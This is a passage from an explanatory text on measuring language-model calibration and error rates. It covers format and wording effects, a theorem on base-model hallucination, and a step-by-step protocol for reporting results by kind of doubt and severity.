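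A difference in abstention rates doesn't show that a model is more cautious about one subject if the two sets of questions also differ in format, as when trivia questions have four options and dose questions are true/false. A guess is right half the time on a balanced true/false test and a quarter of the time with four options. On a test of Nordic grammar with balanced labels, the *Zuse* model was 72.6% accurate, but only 8% of its answers could be accepted without the error rate exceeding 5%.

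Accuracy also depends on wording. When Sharma and colleagues reworded the rule for ticket priority, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points. A calibration result for one wording may therefore not hold when users phrase the question differently.

### Why a low calibration error does not mean few falsehoods

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.30, and 300 of them are correct. Its calibration error is zero, but it has made 700 false statements. Users can ignore most of them if they see the confidence scores, but get no warning if they see only the answers.

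Conversely, a system that is always right but always reports 0.80 confidence has a calibration error of 0.20. Calibration error and the number of errors are therefore separate results, and a report needs both.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues makes a related argument about base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. They prove that, even if every training text is true,

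error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid replies / wrong replies) − δ

The misclassification rate measures how badly the model's probabilities separate valid replies from wrong ones when half the replies tested are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. The fraction is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where 364 of 365 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces the replies it gives a high probability with how often those replies occur in the training text.

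Standard training tends to make δ small, so a well-trained base model must make errors on facts that it can't tell from falsehoods. For instance, the paper predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that never makes such errors must have a large δ. Suppose that in the training text, 80% of birthday questions are answered with a date and 20% with "I don't know." A model that always replies "I don't know" is never wrong, but its rate of that reply is 80 percentage points higher than in the training text, so δ is 0.80.

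This kind of calibration differs from the one in the rest of this section, because δ concerns how often a model produces a text, not how confident the model says it is. The theorem doesn't prevent a finished system from being both truthful and calibrated in the usual sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of known answers could avoid all errors by saying "I don't know" to everything else.

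### A reporting protocol

Which outcome counts as correct depends on the kind of doubt, and how much evidence a group needs depends on how severe an error would be.

| Kind of doubt | What counts as correct | Report when errors cost little | Add when errors cost much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | A reference source or an expert's judgement | Error rate, calibration error and its direction | An upper bound on the error rate above the threshold in use, and a description of every error |
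| **Preference: the user's meaning or taste** | What the user says they meant or later chooses | How well predictions match choices | How often the system acted on a wrong guess without asking |
| **Preference: reasonable disagreement** | The spread of raters' judgements | Distance between the predicted and actual spread | Which views the replies left out, and who might be harmed by this |
| **Wording** | Whether readers understand and do the same thing | A spot check | A test in which readers act on each version, such as measuring out a dose |

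For each group of questions, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Define the groups before the test, by kind of doubt, severity and subject. Have at least two people label severity without seeing the system's answers, and record where they disagree.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate for each group and calculate the sample size from it. Collect rare, dangerous questions separately.
3. Keep the format the same across groups where possible, and ask each question in several wordings. Count the wordings of one question as a cluster, not as independent cases.
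4. Use separate labelled questions to choose thresholds and recalibrate scores. Do not change either after seeing the test results.
5. Report the number of independent questions, the coverage, and the number of errors among the answers given, with an upper bound on the error rate.
6. Report average confidence minus the share correct, keeping the sign. Add the calibration error, the number and type of bins, and the value expected by chance.
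7. Have experts grade a random sample again in every group, including answers that the first grader accepted.
8. Give the result for each group before any average. If a group is too small to test against its limit, say so and leave its result open, even if the pooled figure meets the limit.
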